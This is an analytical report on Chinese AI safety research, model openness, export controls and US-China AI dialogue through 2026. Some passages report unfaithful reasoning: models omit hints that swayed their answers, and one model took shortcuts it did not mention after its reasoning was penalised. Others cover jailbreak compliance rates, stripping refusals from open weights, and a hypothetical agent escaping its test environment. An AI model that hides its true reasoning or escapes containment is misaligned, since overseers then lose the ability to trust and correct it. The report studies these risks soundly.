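Chinese research on AI safety has grown quickly. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a report by Concordia AI, counted nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier model safety over the six months to spring 2024, and identified 11 research groups that wrote a large share of them. Concordia AI's database shows a rise from a couple of papers a month in 2023 to 50 or 60 by mid-2026. These counts include work on other subjects, such as misuse in biology and making models forget dangerous knowledge, so they do not show how fast interpretability research has grown.

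Peking University, Tsinghua and Fudan have all contributed to this work, as have the companies Alibaba and Microsoft. The government supports at least some of it. In the knowledge neurons paper, Peking University researchers acknowledged money from a national key research programme and the National Natural Science Foundation of China. The Llama Scope team included researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose director chairs TC260's working group on AI safety. According to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*, China has also called internationally for more investment in research on interpretability, transparency and safety, through the Global AI Governance Action Plan released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

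*Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a position paper from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tsinghua, proposes a larger plan for safety research. It argues that safety and capability should advance in balance, like a 45-degree line on a graph of the two. It defines five levels of trustworthiness: perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration. It also arranges research on a "causal ladder", inspired by that of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl's ladder goes from observing that two things occur together, to changing one to see what happens to the other, to working out what would have happened if things had been different.

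Pearl's ladder is a good way to judge the research on neurons and features. Finding a feature that is active whenever a model repeats itself is only an observation. Suppressing the feature and seeing the repetition stop is stronger evidence, and the best Chinese studies reach this level, with random or unrelated parts as controls. The top of the ladder is much harder to reach. To explain a particular refusal, researchers would have to work out whether the model would still have refused with a certain neuron inactive, while allowing for other parts of the network that might have taken over its function.

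## What Chinese developers disclose about their models, 2025–2026

Outsiders can experiment on a model's neurons and features only if its developer publishes the weights. Several leading Chinese developers do, which has earned them a reputation for openness. But Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* cautions that openness in AI can mean many things. Developers make at least three separate decisions: whether to publish the weights, whether to show the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and how much to document about training data, methods and safety tests.

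Model weights are most useful to researchers. A model's written reasoning is more useful to an ordinary user, if it is accurate. Regulators and business customers need documentation, because the weights do not show where the training text came from or which safety tests the company ran. A company can share one of these freely and disclose little of another, as DeepSeek has done.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its Nature paper

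DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. R1 works through a problem in writing before it answers, and DeepSeek showed users the whole text, while OpenAI showed only a summary for its comparable model, o1.

In September 2025 Nature published *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, by Guo, Yang and colleagues at DeepSeek. Eight experts reviewed the paper, and Nature published their comments alongside it. Almost no company had put a major language model through peer review before.

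The paper is most informative about the training method. The model writes several responses to the same question, and each response i gets a reward rᵢ. The training program then compares that reward with the others:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

Here r̄ is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose the model answers a maths problem four times and only the first answer is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so the first response scores about 1.73 and the others about −0.58 each. Training then makes the first response, including all its reasoning, more likely and the others less likely.

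DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, almost entirely by rewarding it only for correct answers and the right format. Its score on an American maths contest rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

Guo and colleagues put the cost of turning their existing base model into R1 at $294,000. They also listed how many training questions they used in each subject, including 26,000 in mathematics. When reviewers asked whether DeepSeek had trained on OpenAI's outputs, the team replied that it had not done so deliberately, but that web pages in the base model's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

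DeepSeek rated R1's safety as moderate without a filter, similar to that of a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and as much better with the filter it runs alongside the model. Anyone who downloads R1 has to set up their own filter. DeepSeek also acknowledged that a user who got past the safeguards could obtain workable plans for making explosives, and that further training could weaken the safeguards.

DeepSeek published samples of its training data but withheld the full dataset and the training code. Outsiders can run and modify R1, but without the full dataset and code they can't retrain it from scratch or check whether a particular book or test question was in the data. In a September 2025 statement to users, DeepSeek said only that the data for initial training came mainly from public internet sources and from third parties that cooperate with the company. The CAC's inspectors can demand more information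 under the Interim Measures.

### Does the visible reasoning explain the answer?

Suppose the chatbot that handles Li Ming's appeal displays its reasoning, which is that the appeal fails because his evidence does not show the merchant's information. He would then know what to dispute. But if the chatbot's instructions contained a manager's note suggesting that it reject the appeal, and it did so because of the note, the displayed reasoning would mislead him.

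For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. DeepSeek's R1 mentioned it 39 per cent of the time on average, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25 per cent. When the hint was an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorised access, R1 mentioned it 19 per cent of the time and Claude 41 per cent.

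R1 did much better on a different test. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pairs of questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether B is longer than A, and checked whether they justified the same answer to both. R1 did so in only 0.37 per cent of pairs. The two results are compatible, because a model can be consistent and still leave out what influenced it. The Anthropic test is closer to the concern of someone in Li Ming's position, though both studies used a model that was old by late 2026.

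R1-Zero's maths scores rose as it learned to write longer solutions, which suggests that R1's written reasoning helps it reach correct answers. But R1-Zero's rewards depended on the answer and the format, not on whether the reasoning accurately described what influenced the answer.

DeepSeek also shaped the reasoning of the released R1 more directly. It trained the model on examples written in the first person because users find that style more engaging, though its researchers warned in the Nature paper that this might lead people to trust the model too much. They also scored R1's reasoning, as well as its final answers, for harmlessness. Scoring the reasoning is understandable for a company that shows users all of it, but it could also teach a model to keep certain thoughts out of the text.

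*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a similar case at Google, in which a training run accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was mostly solved. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

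Chinese developers may find that policy harder to follow. Reasoning shown to the public is presumably generated content under the Interim Measures, so the developer is responsible for keeping it free of banned material. The developer could filter the reasoning it displays and keep the original text for its safety staff or an inspector. If it instead trained the model to write acceptable reasoning, there would be no unfiltered original for them to inspect.

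A model may show no reasoning on politically sensitive topics, where a user might most want an explanation. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) examined a smaller version of R1 with 70 billion parameters. It found that on such topics the model tended to omit its usual reasoning and give answers that appeared memorised and matched the Communist Party's position.

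### Two indices and seventeen promises

Two indices rate companies on their disclosure and safety practices. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The researchers used reports from the companies that submitted them and gathered public information on the rest.

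The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader and more subjective. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The experts chose their own weights within each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Developer | Flagship weights published? | Transparency Index, December 2025 (out of 100) | Safety Index, summer 2026: overall | Safety Index, summer 2026: information sharing |
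|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Yes | 32 | F | D− |
| Alibaba | Sometimes | 26 | D− | D |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Yes | Not scored | D− | D |
| OpenAI | No | 35 | C | B− |
| Anthropic | No | 46 | C+ | B+ |

DeepSeek scored three points lower than OpenAI for transparency, even though it publishes the weights of its main models and OpenAI does not. IBM, which also releases open models, scored 95 against an average of just under 41, so open weights don't prevent a high score. Companies generally disclosed least about training data, computing power and what happens after release.

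A Chinese company could lose marks for information sharing in the Safety Index for reasons that have little to do with what it tells its users. Several of the grade's ten indicators concern international or Western schemes, including the EU's code of practice and reporting to a G7 process. Another is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Z.ai answered it, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. None of the indicators covers publishing model weights.

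The Future of Life Institute gave all three Chinese companies an F for risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and outside review of those tests. None had published a safety framework, which sets out the risks a company tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. The institute did find Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers, and credited Alibaba with disclosing more about its models' tendency to misbehave.

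All three had promised more transparency in December 2024, when 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax, Baidu and Huawei, endorsed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance that works closely with CAICT. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, the pledges included funding dedicated safety teams, testing models rigorously, increasing transparency and enabling outside oversight. CAICT asked the companies to report by 15 March 2025 on how their safety teams were organised and which datasets they used in safety evaluations.

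The public evidence on whether they kept these promises is mixed. DeepSeek's Nature paper includes a substantial safety report, and in October 2026 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered DeepSeek's methods for stopping agents from gaming their rewards, so the company does some of the promised research. But Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises DeepSeek and Alibaba for releasing capable open models without safety evaluations comparable to a competitor's. The companies may have told CAICT more than they told the public, but outsiders can't credit them for it unless CAICT confirms it.

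The pledges are also too general for a company to clearly break. Zhipu made a more specific promise in May 2024, when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. Signatories agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Zhipu still had not published one in the summer of 2026.

### Open weights in 2026

Chinese companies kept releasing weights as their models grew larger and more capable. On 27 July 2026, the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, along with a technical report and key parts of its training infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

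Alibaba has been less consistent about releasing model weights. It kept Qwen-3.7 closed, according to the newsletter AI Under Heaven, but then announced that it would open the weights of Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. By late September, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) counted Qwen3.8 among the capable open-weight models.

Companies have commercial reasons to release their models' weights. Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* mentions investment and talent, as well as the chip shortage, which makes it hard for a startup to serve many users while training its next model. The startup needs fewer chips if customers run the model on their own machines. These reasons could weaken if chips became easier to get or a company found it could earn more from a closed model.

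Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the clearest example of a company delaying a release for safety. Z.ai presented the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because the model had become better than planned at finding security flaws. It released them on 28 August. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a German report, gives the company's own test results:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 |
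| ExploitBench (exploiting flaws) | 24.4 | 54.4 |

Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 was slightly better at finding security flaws than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two leading closed models at the time, but worse at exploiting them. Z.ai acknowledged on the model card that these abilities had developed faster than expected. This disclosure is useful because defenders can learn what to prepare for before attackers start using the model.

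Z.ai says it spent two extra weeks on safety evaluation, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The licence requires a security review only for organisations with annual revenue above 10 billion dollars that want to offer the model to others as a service. This requirement might restrain a large cloud company. A criminal group would ignore it but would still need powerful hardware to run the model, since KIberblick puts the minimum at 217 GB.

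The case for publishing weights is that outsiders can examine a model themselves instead of relying on the company's claims. For example, the American company Goodfire trained sparse autoencoders on DeepSeek's full R1 model in 2025 and found features that became active when the model backtracked in its reasoning. Goodfire could do this without DeepSeek giving permission or choosing what it could see. Foreign governments can test an open model in the same way.

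The same access lets people change a model in ways its developer would never accept. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on topics censored in China. Many people would welcome that change, but similar retraining can remove a model's refusal to help with explosives. Hedlin notes that removing such refusals is often easy. Like TC260, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says that developers lose control of the safeguards after release.

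Retraining doesn't always work completely. Rager and colleagues also tested a smaller version of Perplexity's model and found that it started refusing some questions again after they compressed it to use less memory. People who rely on a modified model may not know exactly how it will behave.

Which argument is stronger depends largely on the model's abilities. For R1 in early 2025, the benefits to researchers probably outweighed the added danger. The balance looks worse for a model that can find and exploit software flaws, especially if leading open models are only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, an estimate Hedlin cites from Britain's AI Security Institute. Z.ai's delay helps a little, but a company can't recall the weights if it later discovers a dangerous ability.

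### The October export controls

The Chinese government has begun to take more control over these releases. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and the science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, to the catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or restricts, with comments open until 15 November. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) excludes technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers, so the draft does not cover the weights of R1, Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3.

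In the Xinhua report *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), the commerce ministry's spokesperson explains how the export rules would apply to new releases. Companies would need a licence to open-source a restricted technology, but they would get it automatically and almost immediately. Installing a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad would count as an export, but letting foreigners use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface would not, because the technology itself stays in China.

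Until the new catalogue takes effect, companies must register such exports in advance. An account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration by 22 October, for both open releases and overseas licensing (*China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). It also told AI companies they could continue with their commercial plans "as usual" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*).

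Registration gives information to the government, not the public. The main items on the form are the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value. Safety tests are not among them, so the ministries might not learn from the form whether a model is dangerous.

Observers disagree about how far Beijing will restrict open models. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion article, argues that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the flow of open models, but is not doing so. Two weeks before the draft, Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, had called it unlikely that the most powerful Chinese models would remain free to download. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* says the government may instead treat models differently according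 to their risk.

The draft already points towards such tiers. It would restrict AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities and ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code. A successor to GLM-5.3 might be good at both. If officials applied only the restriction, Z.ai could probably publish the weights under an automatic licence. If they applied the ban, Z.ai could not release the weights abroad, and foreign researchers would see only what the company let them see through its interface.

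## International talks on AI safety involving China, 2023–2026

A foreign government needs the developer's permission or an agreement with Beijing to inspect a Chinese model with private weights. Governments have discussed AI safety with China since 2023 and agreed on some general principles. China and the United States have also agreed on human control of nuclear weapons and on a channel for reporting AI incidents. But none of these agreements lets one country inspect another's models.

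### Bletchley and Geneva

In October 2023 President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which set out China's position for international talks on AI safety. It called on developers to make AI more explainable and predictable, keep it under human control, and build systems that people can review, monitor and trace. It also proposed testing systems according to their level of risk. But it emphasized national sovereignty and did not propose letting foreigners review the systems.

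Two weeks later China took part in the first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in Britain. China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm and that the companies developing them have a special responsibility to test them. They also encouraged these companies to be transparent about how they plan to measure and control dangerous abilities. Like the transparency clause in China's Interim Measures, the declaration does not specify what companies should disclose or to whom.

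On the second day, a smaller group of governments agreed with leading AI companies that governments should help test powerful models before and after release. China had endorsed testing in principle, but it was not part of this arrangement, which would give governments access to models.

American and Chinese officials held their first formal government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both sides called the meeting constructive. The White House said American officials had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese foreign ministry said its officials had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. Neither government announced any joint work on testing.

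The talks helped produce one agreement, in which Xi and President Biden affirmed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It includes no way to verify compliance, and governments are very unlikely to open their nuclear command systems to inspectors.

Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, proposes extending the nuclear agreement to other nuclear powers and adding more detailed methods of assessing and controlling risk. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so China and the United States would have to agree on which uses are unacceptable. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (AI Safety in China, 2026) summarises his proposals and those of several other Chinese experts.

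### What scientists have proposed

Chinese and Western scientists have been more specific about verification than their governments, perhaps because the scientists' statements are not binding. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in October 2023, bring together Western researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and Chinese researchers such as Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang.

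The scientists proposed five red lines at their meeting in Beijing in March 2024. An AI system should not copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out serious cyberattacks. It also should not be able to mislead its developers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines. TC260 gave a similar warning in 2026 about models that deceive their evaluators.

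In Venice that September, the scientists called for research into how governments could verify developers' test results and, eventually, each other's claims. At a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, they asked for specific, verifiable red lines.

More than 100 researchers from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 and agreed on research priorities, published as the Singapore Consensus. They included people from leading American companies and Chinese institutions. The Singapore Consensus divides the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. One priority is infrastructure that would let outsiders evaluate a model thoroughly without exposing the developer's intellectual property, though the document does not commit any company to allowing this. The researchers also argued that even competitors can benefit from sharing some safety research.

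### China's safety network

By 2024 Britain, the United States and several other countries had set up AI safety institutes, which formed an international network without China. In February 2025, around the time of the AI summit in Paris, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as a counterpart to these institutes. It connects existing bodies such as Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank.

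CnAISDA gives foreign institutes a Chinese partner to talk to, and several of its members test models themselves. But the network has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. If a British tester wanted access to a private Chinese model, CnAISDA could help with introductions and technical discussions, but the company or a regulator would have to agree.

China signed the Paris summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain refused. So China has not always been the reluctant party, although the Paris statement did not provide for inspections either.

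### The Beijing summit

The American and Chinese governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years after the Geneva talks. When President Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, he and Xi agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The Chinese foreign ministry announced the agreement without saying what the dialogue would cover.

The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said more specifically that the talks would aim at "halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. This is a reasonable aim, but it would affect the two countries differently, because the surest way to keep a model from criminals is not to publish its weights, and the best open-weight models are Chinese.

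During Trump's visit, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai warned against using AI security as an all-purpose justification for treating open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange as security threats. She favoured exchanging incident reports and evaluation methods if both sides did so equally. She said China would not accept a system of risk assessment or technology review that the United States had defined alone.

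Cai's condition would rule out American inspectors applying American standards in Shanghai, but it might allow each country to inspect the other under rules they had written together. Her proposals, as AI Safety in China summarises them, concern exchanges of information and do not include inspections.

Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, considers a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic. She recommends cooperating in narrow areas where both countries clearly face the same risk, including technical exchanges on safety evaluation, exercises based on possible AI accidents, and a way to communicate about incidents. The two governments later adopted something close to her proposal for communicating about incidents.

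### The Shanghai conference and a new organisation

Xi appeared at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships there with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South. Chinese state media and commentators argued that the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage.

In July 2025, China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. It presented the organisation mainly as a way to share AI's benefits with developing countries and to coordinate rules. In November 2026, China's legislature ratified the agreement to establish it.

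An organisation like this could eventually run common safety tests, which would be especially useful to countries without their own testing institutes. Checking the most capable models would be much harder unless the United States joined, which seems unlikely at present. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in November, Trump vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, as Castillo and Kurtenbach (2026) report in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*.

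### The Washington summit and the incident channel

Bessent had expected the AI talks to start within four to eight weeks of the May summit, but they took four months to start. On 24 September China's commerce ministry said that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue during the latest round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Trade negotiators would need technical staff to discuss how to test a model.

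Bessent also proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent presented the proposal to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and left chip export controls out of it. Beijing had not yet accepted the proposal.

By the end of Xi's visit to Washington five days later, the White House had announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November. It also announced a channel for communicating about incidents and said both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

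The Chinese version is almost the same in substance, but Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) uses "artificial intelligence" throughout and does not mention an agreement to change the name. The difference may not matter much, since the White House uses the new term, "superintelligence", for AI in general. But many researchers use it only for systems far beyond human ability, so the two governments would have to make clear that an accident with an ordinary agent also counts as an incident.

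The United States and China have not publicly defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

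An agent that a Chinese company is testing could break out of its test environment and disable computers at an American hospital. Xiao warns that one country could mistake a malfunction like this for a deliberate attack. Beijing could use the channel to explain quickly that it was an accident, which might prevent retaliation. But American investigators would need evidence such as the agent's logs to confirm the explanation, and neither government has announced a duty to share any.

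The Chinese government might not know about the accident, because the Interim Measures do not cover purely internal models. The channel's usefulness is limited by what companies tell their own governments.

The summit produced no agreed limits on what either country may build or release. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

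Some analysts still considered the modest results worthwhile. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, told the Associated Press that working-level contacts and crisis management could make the relationship's stability more durable (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), three analysts at the American Institute for Security and Technology similarly argue that the two governments need to establish a habit of talking before an emergency occurs.

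### November in Shenzhen

On 10 November, a week before travelling to China, Bessent said that he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This is the closest the American and Chinese governments have come to working together on testing. The Chinese list of outcomes from September mentions risks, benefits and incidents, but not testing.

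Exchanging practices is a fairly small step. American officials might learn, for example, which questions Chinese testers ask about cyberattacks and which results they consider dangerous. They would not necessarily learn how a particular Chinese model scored, and they would not get to test it themselves. Mutual recognition of test results, which the chair of TC260's AI safety group suggested in March, would require much more trust.

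Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November during the APEC summit. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi calls on the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Trump calls for stronger cooperation on subjects including farm products, energy and "super intelligence".

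The next day, Bessent described a more definite result, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's account does not mention this pledge.

Bessent also described the pledge as covering first "any military decisions" and later only major operations. The broader version would bar a drone from choosing and attacking a single vehicle by itself, while the narrower one might allow it if a person had ordered the campaign. Without an agreed text, it is hard to say what would break the pledge. Even with one, a foreign inspector could not tell from a model's weights whether an officer had approved a strike.

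It is also unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place. Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's remarks mentions a session.

The wider APEC meeting was not much more specific. Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired its senior officials' meetings, said members had reached an "important consensus" on AI and were focused on safe deployment and responsible use (AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*, 2026). But Trump and Xi gave quite different speeches two days later. Xi urged countries to keep technology open, while Trump warned against regulation.

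### Why the talks have produced so little

Mutual suspicion is an obvious explanation. Chinese commentators see the American interest in talks as a sign of weakness, and Bessent speaks of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. But the two governments have worked together on drug cases and plan to sign a memorandum on military crisis communication. Suspicion makes inspections harder to arrange, because each side may fear that inspectors will steal secrets, but verification is also most useful between countries that distrust each other.

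Rivalry probably explains the lack of limits better, because American officials give it as their reason. In June Bessent said America's biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). A government that believes this will be reluctant to accept limits that might slow its own companies unless it can be sure the other side is obeying them too.

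Rivalry also keeps important subjects off the agenda. In Geneva, Chinese officials complained about American restrictions, but Bessent's alert proposal left out chip controls, and the United States tightened them again three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Open weights are similarly awkward for China. A deal covering chips and open weights might interest both sides, but neither has publicly offered one.

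The United States and China also describe the dangers differently: Bessent has stressed non-state actors, while Xi has stressed human control. Chinese institutions do not all agree on how urgent loss of control over AI is. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank in Beijing, warned in May that it could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, but CAICT had earlier ranked it as a medium-to-low priority.

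This disagreement about risk should not prevent all cooperation. Bessent, Xiao and Cai all worry about AI-assisted cyberattacks, which would be one of the easier subjects for shared testing. However, both governments may also want models that are good at hacking, which would make cooperation harder.

*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry dismissed calls in September to slow the development of frontier models, arguing that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global AI governance. It also reports that Bessent made no commitment to slow down either. Since neither government wants a slowdown, China's position cannot be the main obstacle to one. Nor does that position explain why the incident channel is so vague, because reporting an accident would not slow anyone's research.

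Each government may also misjudge how much the other already regulates. In an interview released in early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails" but worried that regulation would put the United States behind China, which he said had no such restrictions. China does restrict chatbots offered to its public, though his claim is closer to the truth about limits on how capable a model may become. Better information about each other's rules might remove at least this objection, and it would not require inspections.

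The talks are still new. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of the Washington consultancy The Asia Group says that both sides may prefer to start with something easier, such as farm trade, and build trust from there. Fudan University (2026) considers the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but they will also have to deal with tariffs and a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027.

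## How one country could check another's model, and what Chinese rules and research add

China and the United States have not yet agreed on how any model should behave, so inspectors would have nothing to check. Under a future agreement, a Chinese company might pledge, with Beijing's backing, that its deployed chatbot would refuse to help anyone break into computer networks. American inspectors would then have to find out whether the model they tested was the one the public uses, whether it refused as promised, whether it would also refuse when nobody was testing it, and whether the company had changed it since.

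One country could check another's model by asking it questions, examining its internals, or taking a fingerprint of its weights (a checksum calculated from all of them). It could also use secure hardware, which runs a test in a sealed part of a computer and reveals the result but not the model.

| Method | Is it the deployed model? | Does it refuse as promised? | Would it refuse outside a test? | Has it changed? |
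|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box tests | Can often identify the model or its family | Yes, within statistical limits | Weak evidence | Repeated tests may reveal it |
| White-box access | Only if the deployed weights are the same | Finds failures faster | Better evidence | Yes, by comparing two copies |
| Interpretability | Little help | Can show what produces a refusal | Useful clues, not proof | Can show which parts changed |
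| Weight fingerprint | Yes, if inspectors can link it to the live service | No | No | Yes, on the same condition |
| Secure hardware | Yes, if both sides trust the hardware | Makes a test result credible | No | Yes, if the service keeps running on it |

### How much a test can prove

Refusals are the easiest part to test. Suppose the inspectors send 3,000 dangerous requests and the model refuses them all. If it really fails at a rate p, the chance of this result is

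(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰.

That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.1 per cent. The inspectors can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the model fails no more than about once in a thousand requests. In general, n trials without a failure give an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate at this confidence level.

A failure rate of 0.1 per cent would still allow 100,000 failures in 100 million requests. To lower the limit to one in a million, the inspectors would need about 3 million trials without a failure. They could automate that many short questions, but not that many hours-long hacking exercises.

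The calculation also assumes that the test requests are representative of real ones. Criminals do not pick their requests at random, and they can try again. If each attempt had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of success, someone who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

Testers often use another model to judge the answers. If that model missed half of the harmful ones, the limit would double to 0.2 per cent.

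### American tests of Chinese models

The US government already tests Chinese models without an agreement, which is possible mostly because their developers publish the weights. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, while the American models complied with 8 per cent.

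CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) comes closest to checking the sample pledge. The testers wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious purpose, and sent them with and without a jailbreak. GLM-5.2 refused most of them either way. But it never refused any of the ten tasks that involved building working exploits as an agent and had no openly malicious purpose.

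Z.ai could therefore say it had kept a pledge about "malicious requests", while an American inspector could say it had broken one about "help with hacking". The two governments would need to agree on examples as well as a definition. They would also need to test more than 30 requests, because a model that passed all 30 could still have a failure rate of nearly 10 per cent.

It also matters whether the pledge covers the model or the service. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers without adding any filters. It did not test Z.ai's own service and noted that results there might differ. Testing a downloaded copy is a sensible way to find out what a criminal could do with one, but it shows less about what Z.ai's customers experience. Anyone who downloads the model can remove its refusals, so a pledge about open weights could only cover the model as Z.ai released it.

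The British and American institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 before its weights were public. Moonshot introduced the model on 16 July 2026, and UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before the weights. The testers ran only a selection of cyber tests because of how the model was hosted:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
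|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (41 real software flaws) | 24% | 32% | Well above Kimi K3 |
| Flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chose | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Steps completed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 11 on average | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |

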